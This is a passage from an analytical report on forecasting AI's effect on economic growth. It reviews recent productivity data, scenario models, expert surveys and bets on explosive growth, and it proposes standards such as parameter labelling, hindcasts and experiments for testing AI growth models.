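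In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses total factor productivity (TFP) to separate out the part of this growth that comes from better technology.

| Growth, % a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Output per hour has grown one percentage point faster than before, but TFP has grown only 0.2 points faster. Investment and more intensive use of existing workers and machines contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly twice as much as in 2005–2022. Some of that investment is in AI equipment, and growth accounting counts new equipment as contributing to growth once firms install it, whether or not it turns out to be worth the money.

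The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the results showed the same split and were also inconclusive, although the computer boom was already under way. The parallel gives some reason for optimism, but it is a single case, and the researchers don't report how often a similar split was not followed by high growth. A "high-growth period" in this model also means something like the late 1990s, so even a probability of 100 percent would not be evidence of explosive growth.

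### Whether AI caused the pickup

The timing counts against AI as the original cause. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), dates the faster growth from mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, when investment in AI was still small. He suggests that the pandemic may have helped, because more people changed jobs and started businesses. AI could still be contributing now.

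If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compares each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Industries with more AI did improve more, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles when retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, is excluded. Li compares 2024–2025 with 2006–2019 and finds that, of the four industries with the highest adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services increased its contribution by more than other industries. As with the growth regressions, the answer depends on the period and on one unusual observation.

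Data on individual firms look more favourable. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports that a study by Tania Babina and colleagues found 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth from 2018 to 2024 at firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster than average. But well-run firms that were already growing fast may have been more likely to hire AI specialists, and most of the period came before generative AI was widely available.

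Simple arithmetic also implies a small effect on national productivity. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of the country's work with AI in mid-2026. If AI halved the cost of that work, and labour makes up 60 percent of all costs, the saving would be 0.4 percent of total costs. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, this would add little more than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Such a small effect would be hard to detect in national statistics, so the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence about how useful AI is where it has been adopted.

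### When the models' predictions separate

Korinek and colleagues report that their three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Muted effects today could mean that AI's impact will remain modest, or that a much larger change is only beginning.

Suppose the share of work done with AI grows at a constant rate from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to either 4 percent by mid-2030, as in their modest scenario, or 30 percent, as in their extreme one. By mid-2027 the share would be 1.8 percent in the modest scenario and 3.0 percent in the extreme one. Even if the productivity gain on each task had already reached its 2030 value, TFP would differ between the two by only about 1 percent. Revisions to official data can be almost as large. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised estimated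 productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, a difference that adds up to roughly 1 percent over six years.

Some predictions can be checked sooner. The default version of GATE, Epoch AI's model, predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, but it assumes investment that did not take place. Elon Musk expects US growth above 3.3 percent next year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Growth that high would be consistent with either a strong ordinary year or the start of an acceleration. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the six years to a singularity start only when AI does all software research, so ordinary growth before then doesn't count against the model.

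In the early years, other quantities differ more clearly than GDP does. The values below are for 2030 and come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, its technical report, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
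| Unemployment | up 0.1 points | 4.6% | nearly 12% |
| Employment in cognitive jobs | little change | down 4% | down more than 20% |

The share of work done with AI should be the first measure to differ between explosive and ordinary growth, because the other changes follow from it, but it is hard to measure. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, so a firm that uses it for one email a day gives the same answer as one that has automated its accounts.

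Labour's share of income has been measured for longer, but its level depends on the definition. Axios reports a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the model starts from 60 percent. The share was also falling before generative AI existed, so the speed of the fall would be more informative than the level. In the extreme scenario, the share drops by almost 15 percentage points in about four years.

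Rising unemployment could mean a recession, which usually affects most occupations. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises among cognitive workers and falls among everyone else. Pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5 percent below its path without AI, and pay for other work ends up 34 percent above it. A recession would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But AI might not produce it either if robotics advances rapidly, because robots would compete with the electricians and nurses whose wages rise in the model.

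If models in which AI improves itself are right, the first signs would probably appear inside AI companies. Research there could pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration described by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues while GDP still looked normal. Korinek told Axios that we should learn in the next year or two how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing, though unrelated economic shocks may obscure the early signs.

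### What GDP leaves out

If someone stops paying an accountant $300 and has a free chatbot do the same tax return, measured GDP falls by $300, at least until the accountant finds other work. Korinek and colleagues assign no value to household use of AI because it lies largely outside GDP. Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI.

New products cause a different problem, because statisticians calculate real growth by valuing this year's goods at last year's prices, and a product that did not exist last year had no price. Phil Trammell says in an Epoch AI interview that real GDP "is not a quantity". A thousandfold increase in computing can be measured physically, but how much it adds to real GDP depends on the prices statisticians use to compare computing with haircuts and housing.

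Companies also make investments that nobody records as output. If a firm pays employees to reorganise it around AI, the accounts show the cost but no output, whereas an office built by those employees would count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising, and too high later, when they benefit from an asset missing from the accounts. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson, in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, says that for earlier technologies productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10 percent.

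An error of that size could hide the difference between growth of 2 and 3 percent a year, but not growth of 15 or 30 percent, unless most of the new output never appeared in a market. The J-curve is therefore a reasonable explanation for weak effects today, but a poor defence of a model that predicted explosive growth by now.

### What experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and members of the public. The median forecast in all five groups was 2.5 percent annual GDP growth. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

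The respondents did not expect AI to stall. They also considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can operate robots in any home or factory.

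A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios left open how quickly firms would adopt it. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance.

In the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4 percent a year, and economists 3.5 percent. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with about half of the fall due to AI. These would be large changes, but the US economy grew about that fast after the Second World War. Models with full automation assume conditions only somewhat more extreme, yet produce far higher growth. The economists mentioned slow adoption, ageing, regulation and infrastructure shortages, any of which could account for the difference. The median also doesn't show the wide range of outcomes a forecaster may consider possible. Someone whose central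 forecast is 3.5 percent may still give growth of 15 percent a one-in-ten chance.

Cunningham had suggested that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in experts' long-run growth forecasts into two parts, and found that most of it came from disagreement about how much growth a given pace of AI progress would bring. The rest came from disagreement about how likely each pace is. For example, if two hypothetical economists both expect growth of 4 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 2.8 percent. If both give rapid progress a 25 percent chance and still expect 2 percent growth without it, but one expects 3 percent growth with it and the other 10 percent, their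 forecasts are 2.25 and 4.0 percent.

Better AI would therefore not be enough to bring them together. The survey came before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem, and economists may have raised their estimates of what AI can do since then. But someone who expects powerful AI to add one percentage point to growth has little reason to change that number because of a proof. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two camps as far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs differ. In the survey, disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups. The people who make public forecasts may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

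Survey answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. When Korinek and colleagues asked the American public about AI's abilities, adoption and usefulness and put the median answers into their model, it projected that GDP in 2030 would be about 8 percent higher than without AI. In their similar "substantial" scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent. When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The surveys took place at different times, but the gap is large. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

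A survey like this is good evidence of what informed people believe and how widely they differ, but it can't show that a model is right. The forecasters with excellent records earned them on other questions, and nobody has a record of predicting what happens when machines can do most work.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet money on whether AI would drive explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of three separate bets at the same odds.

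| Expects fast growth | Stake | Does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill is a philosopher, and Moll is the economist who wrote with Imas. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest quarterly value from a year or more earlier. Recovery from a recession alone doesn't count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

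Official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis decide the outcome. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the money to a charity that works on AI safety or on reducing other risks to humanity's survival. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives Moll's stake as $80,000 and adds Dwarkesh Patel to the side betting on fast growth and Robin Hanson to the other side. None of this is in the August terms, so it may describe later additions.

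At four to one, the bet breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent, but this doesn't mean that anyone believes the probability is 20 percent. Moll would expect to gain $9,000 if he thought it was 2 percent, and $5,000 if he thought it was 10 percent. People betting on fast growth may need a probability somewhat above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, because they would be paid in a much richer economy, where an extra dollar probably matters less to them.

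A win for the fast side would be strong evidence against several models. Acemoglu's forecast and Jones and Tonetti's projection from historical patterns would be far too low, and Moll and Imas would be wrong that growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. But automating existing office work could produce one very fast year without any feedback from research, so a win would not show that a singularity was coming.

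We would learn much less from a loss by the fast side, because 15 percent is a demanding threshold. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to 2030. If the population grew by 0.5 percent, growth per person would be 14.8 percent, just short of the threshold and close enough for the parties to wait for the third estimate. Roodman's curve for world output becomes infinite in 2047 but implies growth of only about 13 percent in 2033. Growth could also reach Amodei's 10 to 15 percent without the fast side winning. Moll would win the $10,000 even if output per person grew by 12 percent a year, fast enough to double in just over six years.

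A rough calculation shows that a year of 15 percent growth would be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a sceptical model gives such a year a 1 percent chance, an optimistic model gives it 40 percent, and somebody considers the two equally likely. If the fast year happens, the optimistic model's probability rises from 50 to about 98 percent. If it doesn't, the sceptical model's probability rises only to 62 percent. The absence of a fast year would also be no evidence against models that place the explosion later in the century, or against claims about full automation if machines still couldn't do most work by 2033.

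*Explosive Growth Bet* quotes the terms of an earlier bet with a later deadline. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Roodman's model gives an even chance of 30 percent annual growth by 2043, so a loss for Barnett would count against that model more than the 2033 bet could. The energy condition complicates this, because Barnett could win if data centres caused a surge in energy use in a year when output grew by much less than 30 percent.

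## Which lessons carry over, and standards for testing AI growth models

It will be years before anyone can use GDP figures and bets to tell which AI growth models are more accurate. Until then, readers have to judge the models by how the modelers chose their numbers and tested their results, much as economists judged growth regressions in the 1990s. The comparison is useful only if the models and the regressions fail in similar ways.

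### Faults the two literatures share

Cross-country growth regressions and AI growth models both allow many defensible specifications that give different answers. Whitfill and Wu, for example, have two estimates of how easily researchers can replace computing power. With the larger of the two standard errors they report for each estimate, the 95 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.9 in the first version of their equation and −0.9 to 0.7 in the second. A reader who saw only one version would rule out the estimate from the other. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, controlling for training compute should not have changed its estimate. The change counts against the first version, although that version has the better data.

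Weak identification is also a problem for both growth regressions and AI growth models. It makes it hard to separate the effects of different policies in the regressions, and those of λ and 1−φ in the AI models. Data revisions can affect both as well. The Penn World Table has changed several times, and estimates of algorithmic progress could change if companies disclosed the computing power used for their recent models.

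Independent observations are scarce. The regressions had about a hundred countries, whereas Whitfill and Wu had four companies, which also learn from each other and from outsiders. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the example of residual connections, a design feature that language models inherited from work on computer vision. Counting papers on language or staff at AI companies leaves out that research effort.

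### Why the comparison may be unfair

The regressions went wrong largely because economists were searching through more than 90 candidate causes with little theory to choose among them, and journals preferred significant results. Economists build an AI growth model from a few stated mechanisms and derive their implications. If machines can do all work and an economy can build more machines, faster growth follows by algebra, and revisions to the Penn World Table don't affect that derivation. The regression results that lasted best were also the ones economists had derived from theory beforehand.

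A model's results can also be sensitive to a parameter because the real system is. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.99 further fissions and grows if it causes 1.01, and this sensitivity isn't a flaw in the theory of chain reactions. Many AI growth models have a similar threshold, so a small change in r should sometimes change the result completely.

There are also fewer theories to choose from. Brock and Durlauf point out that one growth theory doesn't exclude another. This is true of weak links and automated research too, but a modeller can include both in one model, as Jones and Tonetti do.

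This defence works for the conditional result that certain assumptions imply explosive growth. It doesn't extend to predicted dates and growth rates, which also depend on parameter values. Physicists could use their theory because they had measured the multiplication factor in small piles of uranium and graphite before they built the first reactor in 1942. Nobody has yet made a comparable measurement for AI research. Choosing which mechanisms to include can also become a specification search, as Potlogea and Ho feared when they added ones that slow growth to the GATE model.

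### What a missing margin of error can hide

Calibrated models are in one respect harder to test than the regressions. A regression coefficient comes with a standard error, anyone with the data can check it, and it can fail by turning out to be insignificant. When a modeller sets parameters to match known facts, the model can't be tested against those facts, and the modeller usually reports a growth path without a margin of error. Readers also can't see how many parameter values the modeller tried first.

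Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much this can hide. Whether growth explodes in their central case depends on a number they call Φ, the strength of the whole feedback loop:

Φ = r · (θ_L + θ_K · s/(1−s))

Here r is the returns to research, and s is capital's long-run share of income. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes workers θ_L percent better at their tasks and machines θ_K percent better at theirs. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth.

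The calibration based on US private business has an r of one third, θ_L of 0.5, θ_K of 4.13 and s of about 0.36, so Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only 2.5 percent in 2075. The calibration based on the computer industry has a Φ of 2.06.

A Φ of 0.95 is close to the threshold of 1. It reaches 1 if r rises from 0.333 to 0.35, the value in the Anthropic Institute model that Charles Jones also helped to write. Erdil and colleagues estimated the same ratio with a standard error of 0.06. If that standard error applies here, the 95 percent interval for Φ runs from 0.62 to 1.29. Long-run growth could then be as low as 1.6 percent a year or could explode, with about a 40 percent chance of an explosion. These figures account only for uncertainty about r.

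The forecast for 2075 would probably change much less, because growth accelerates slowly whenever Φ is near 1. Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can never do. In the private business calibration, the resulting paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, then growth explodes in one and falls towards 0.5 percent in another. Their claim of a slow start is therefore more secure than any claim about long-run growth, but readers have to do the calculation themselves to find this out.

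A standard error wouldn't be enough either, because Whitfill and Wu's standard errors were far too small to cover the difference between the estimates from their two equations. The lessons from growth regressions therefore apply to the numbers in AI growth models, but hardly at all to the algebra that connects them.

### When climate policy relied on fragile estimates

Climate economists have already faced a similar problem in using growth regressions to predict the cost of warming. They estimate how temperature has affected GDP in the past, then apply that estimate to a future climate.

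Long-run projections depend heavily on whether the equation has temperature affecting the level of GDP or its growth rate. If a hotter climate lowers the level of GDP by 1 percent, GDP in 80 years is 1 percent lower. If it lowers growth from 2 to 1 percent a year, GDP is 55 percent lower by then. *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) compared 800 plausible specifications by cross-validation, fitting each one to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. Many performed equally well, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best-performing models in which temperature affects growth, the 95 percent interval for 2100 ran from a GDP loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent. Models in which temperature affects the level of GDP gave losses centred on 1 to 3 percent.

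An out-of-sample test can therefore fail to distinguish between models with completely different long-run implications, because small differences in yearly growth are hard to detect but compound over decades. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether more research raises the level of technology or its growth rate. A model of AI growth could pass a hindcast and still be badly wrong about 2060.

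The second case is *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in *Nature* in 2024, in which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz predicted that climate change would lower world income by 19 percent within 26 years, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, built the results into scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. Solomon Hsiang and two co-authors then found that much of the long-run effect came from faulty data for Uzbekistan. Without it, the predicted loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 percent.

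Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and accounted for correlation between neighbouring regions. Their estimate of the mid-century loss fell only to 17 percent, but its range widened to 6 to 31 percent. They considered the changes too large for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025.

Leaving out one country at a time is among the easiest tests to run, and central banks could have asked for it before adopting the estimate. The error mattered far more for 2100 than for mid-century, so an estimate that is useless for 2100 can still be good enough for a policy model that only uses the mid-century figure. AI growth models should likewise be judged separately for near and distant dates.

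Fragile estimates can still inform a decision. Brock and Durlauf object to treating a statistically insignificant coefficient as proof that a policy doesn't matter. They want researchers to report a probability distribution over outcomes, which a government can combine with its own aims. Suppose a scheme to support displaced workers costs $1 billion to prepare and would save $20 billion if AI caused mass unemployment. The scheme is worth preparing if the probability of mass unemployment is above 5 percent, so a government doesn't need to know whether it is 10 or 40 percent.

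### Showing where each parameter comes from

To stop calibration from hiding weak identification, a modeller can label each parameter as estimated from relevant data, borrowed from another setting, or assumed. These labels combine existing practices, but no author mentioned here uses exactly this scheme. Jones and Tonetti come close with a table that separates values from their own accounting, values chosen to match data, and values from the literature. They also admit they chose one number, the 0.5 percent a year by which workers improve at their tasks, "via introspection".

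Cunningham and colleagues go further by listing, for each quantity in their model of AI research, the existing data, the weaknesses of those data and a better measurement. Such a list takes a few days to make and fills a page or two.

The label on a number should name its original source, because naming only an intermediate source can mislead. The table labels Jones and Tonetti's automation shares as results from the first half of their paper, which is correct, but those results came from a language model's judgement of each task.

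Modellers who borrow a parameter value should state what it originally measured. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a common formula for how researchers and computing power combine. When the formula's parameter ρ is below zero, neither can fully replace the other. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter", so people often take a value from other parts of the economy. Calling that value "standard" does not show how much the result depends on it. If computing power has a weight of one half, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ), which is about 6 at ρ = −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and about 1,000 at −0.1.

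### Varying parameters and structure together

Modellers usually test sensitivity by changing one parameter at a time, which misses combinations. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ in terms of the automation rate x and σ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 0.5 percent is the assumed improvement of workers, and the 3 percent is initial output growth. With x at its measured value of 1.7 percent, Φ reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32, just above the paper's chosen value of 0.3. At σ = 0.5, the value in the January draft, Φ would be about 1.3. But if the true automation rate is half the measured rate, Φ stays below 1 until σ reaches about 0.66. Readers would learn more from the boundary where Φ equals 1 than from a list of results for selected values of σ.

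Several researchers already vary all their parameters at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives each parameter a probability distribution that treats equal percentage changes as equally likely, then runs the model on many random draws. One parameter is how far software efficiency can improve before it hits a limit. Its range is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, which allows for very different outcomes.

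In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models taxes in an automated economy where AI profits may go to foreign owners. Wossnig uses a Sobol analysis, which divides the variation in the model's results among its inputs and their combinations. Wossnig reports which taxes work better under which conditions instead of predicting amounts, and warns that some sensitivity figures are imprecise because the number of runs was limited.

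Drawing parameters at random takes little compute for a small model, but it tests only one model structure. In most of Wossnig's runs, AI owners collect about an eighth of output. If their share instead rises with automation, it could reach a quarter or even approach half, and foreigners would end up owning almost all capital rather than about 70 percent. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, software efficiency can't rise by several factors of ten in a year unless the whole economy grows by more than 1,000 percent. No choice of parameters lets the model represent explosive growth confined to AI companies.

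Ho and Whitfill show how changing a model's structure can reverse its conclusion on the same data. Using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power since late 2022, they get an r of about 0.96 if automated researchers can expand total research effort without more computing power. That is close enough to 1 to make an explosion plausible. If computing power instead accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, r falls to a third of that value, about 0.32, which is far below 1.

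Building a second structure can take months. The exercise can also be too strict, as extreme bounds analysis was. Authors can partly avoid this by reporting the boundary itself and their reasons for thinking the truth lies on one side of it. The proposal to make that boundary the main result, across structures as well as parameters, is a synthesis, but it clearly builds on extreme bounds analysis.

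### Hindcasts and dated predictions

If a model is fitted to the whole historical record, no historical data are left to test it on. Jones and Tonetti use data for 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 to set the shape of automation in their model. They could instead fit the model to data up to an earlier date and predict the rest, as Roodman did for world output.

A rough version of this test uses the estimated automated share of tasks, which rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975. If the share not yet automated had kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, the automated share would have reached 79 percent by 2023, very close to the estimate of 81 percent. But a language model produced all the estimates, and its training data covered the whole period, so its early labels are not independent of the later ones. Capital's share of income is a better test because statisticians measured it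 at the time. It was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 1975 and 33 percent in 2000, then rose to 42 percent by 2023. If the model had been calibrated in 2000, it would have had to predict that rise to pass.

Hindcasts of this sort take little work when the data already exist, but they should use the version of the data available at the time, which is harder to find. Modellers also know the history when they choose their equations, so a hindcast is never an entirely blind test.

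Near-term predictions avoid the problem of hindsight, which makes GATE's forecast for 2027 useful. Potlogea and Ho wanted qualitative insights from the model, but its forecast can still be checked against that year's data. Jones and Tonetti's calibration based on the computer industry implies growth above 6 percent by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, compared with 2 percent in their other calibration. They regard this calibration as an extreme case, so if its predictions fail, that would show that the economy isn't behaving like the computer industry, but it wouldn't refute the rest of their model.

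A good prediction specifies in advance the quantity, the date, the data source and the result that would count against the model. This combined standard is the report's own synthesis, though the bets described earlier meet most of it. Modellers who make such predictions mainly risk their reputations. A prediction can't test a model if it depends on a condition that nobody meets, such as the enormous AI investment behind GATE's forecast. Modellers could rerun GATE with actual investment and publish that forecast beside the original.

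Companies may provide some of the data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects them to report how far they have automated their research, under voluntary commitments and new laws. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. A growth model could predict when a company will cross that threshold, which should happen well before GDP changes much. But companies would be measuring their own progress, and they would have an interest in the result.

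### Repeating the results with other data and open code

Ciccone and Jarociński showed how unstable the growth regressions were by running them on three versions of one data set. An AI modeller could similarly rerun a model with each of the rival estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list. Jones and Tonetti could rerun theirs with task labels from a different language model or from historians.

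Publishing the code makes such checks much easier. Ho and Whitfill link to the code for their estimates based on counts of papers. Wossnig describes 142 automated tests and corrects a more dramatic result from an earlier, badly calibrated version.

Jones and Tonetti's draft has an inconsistency that code would resolve. They calculate capital's long-run share of income as 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ controls how steeply machines' advantage falls as tasks get harder. They print μ as 3.46 and the share as about 0.36, but a μ of 3.46 gives a share of 0.41. Φ would then be 1.13 instead of 0.95, and growth would explode in the private business case too. Their reported results do follow if μ is 3.93, the value they print for a neighbouring parameter, so they probably swapped the two labels. If so, the mistake doesn't affect their results, but a reader who rebuilt the model from the printed table would reach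 the opposite conclusion about the long run.

Researchers need some time to document code before sharing it. Data are harder to share because AI companies treat their spending on research and computing as confidential. A result can also be replicated and still be wrong, because everyone who runs the same code on the same faulty data will get the same wrong answer, and alternative data sets may have the same fault.

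### Experiments on the parameters that matter most

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. A second experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. They also suggest controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better data, because a software-driven explosion would be less likely if better data accounted for a large share of that progress.

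Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising the number of researchers as well as the computing power. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI systems in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would be cheap but might not answer the question. Suppose researchers account for a third of research spending and computing power for the rest. With computing power fixed, total research effort would rise by these factors for three values of σ, here the elasticity between researchers and computing power:

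| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |

To distinguish two very different futures, a manager would have to tell a 20 percent improvement from a 30 percent one. An experiment that only doubled the staff would require the same fine distinction. The difference would be obvious if the staff grew a hundredfold, but only AI researchers can be multiplied that far at a reasonable cost. Using AI labour would also test the kind of researcher the models are about.

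Companies could supply some of the missing numbers simply by disclosing them. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability is γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. They put γ, which compares the value of better AI researchers with that of more of them, at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Reaching their 15 percent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would take about half of research spending if γ is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if γ is 0.15. Their other estimate of the gain, from engineers' reports, is 9 percent, which would require a share between 30 and 60 percent. Yet they think the actual share is still low. Either γ is out of date, or the engineers overestimate the benefit, or companies already spend more on running AI systems for research than outsiders assume.

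The reported gains differ a lot. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 times in the document it published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the number of lines of code each of its engineers merges per day has risen about eightfold since 2024. These figures measure different things, and none measures total research progress. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial to measure the gain from more capable AI directly.

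Experiments have their own weaknesses. A trial lasting a few weeks will miss ideas that take a year to produce results. Testing whether small-scale results hold for the largest models requires enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill also warn that results from a good experiment can still go into a bad model. The standard research equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts almost instant progress from a vast AI workforce. Phil Trammell has proposed a version with such a limit, but its parameters are even harder to estimate. One reader, commenting on a repost of their article, doubts that the experiments are feasible and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. The two approaches could complement each other, since the models have to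 account for both which tasks AI will take over and what happens afterwards.

### Two models that disagree

Jones and Tonetti expect a slow acceleration if AI follows historical patterns. The innovation-network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues can produce a singularity within six years of full automation of software research. The table applies the standards to both, and the tests in its last four rows are suggestions.

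| | Jones and Tonetti | Innovation-network model |
|---|---|---|
| Least secure inputs | Task labels from a language model, and the rate at which workers improve | The share of research that AI does in each field, and the links between fields |
| Where the conclusion changes | In the private business case, growth explodes if σ exceeds about 0.32 or r exceeds 0.35 | No explosion if the feedback loops together are too weak |
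| Hindcast | Fit to 1950–2000, then predict capital's share in 2023 | Fit to data before 2015, then predict progress in chips and software |
| Dated prediction | Growth above 6% by 2030 if the economy follows the computer industry | Software progress speeds up each year after AI takes over software research |
| Other data | Task labels from historians or other language models | Estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
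| Most useful measurement | How much labour tasks used just before machines took them over | Research progress with many more AI researchers and fixed computing power |

The models differ less in theory than their headline results suggest. In both, automation feeds back into research, and growth can explode if that feedback is strong enough. The important difference is how automation spreads. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas are made with the same output as everything else, so a single process automates research and the rest of the economy together. In the innovation-network model, AI can automate software research years before it automates nursing or construction. Varying σ or r within Jones and Tonetti's model would not show how much the results depend on assuming a single process.

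Data could show which description is more accurate. If research were automating no faster than the rest of the economy, AI companies should rely on AI about as much as other firms do. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is not the case at OpenAI, where the share of research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. By contrast, nine in ten of the more than 5,000 executives in a survey they cite said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The comparison favours treating research separately from the rest of the economy, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough for an explosion, because a company can use far more AI without making proportionally faster progress.
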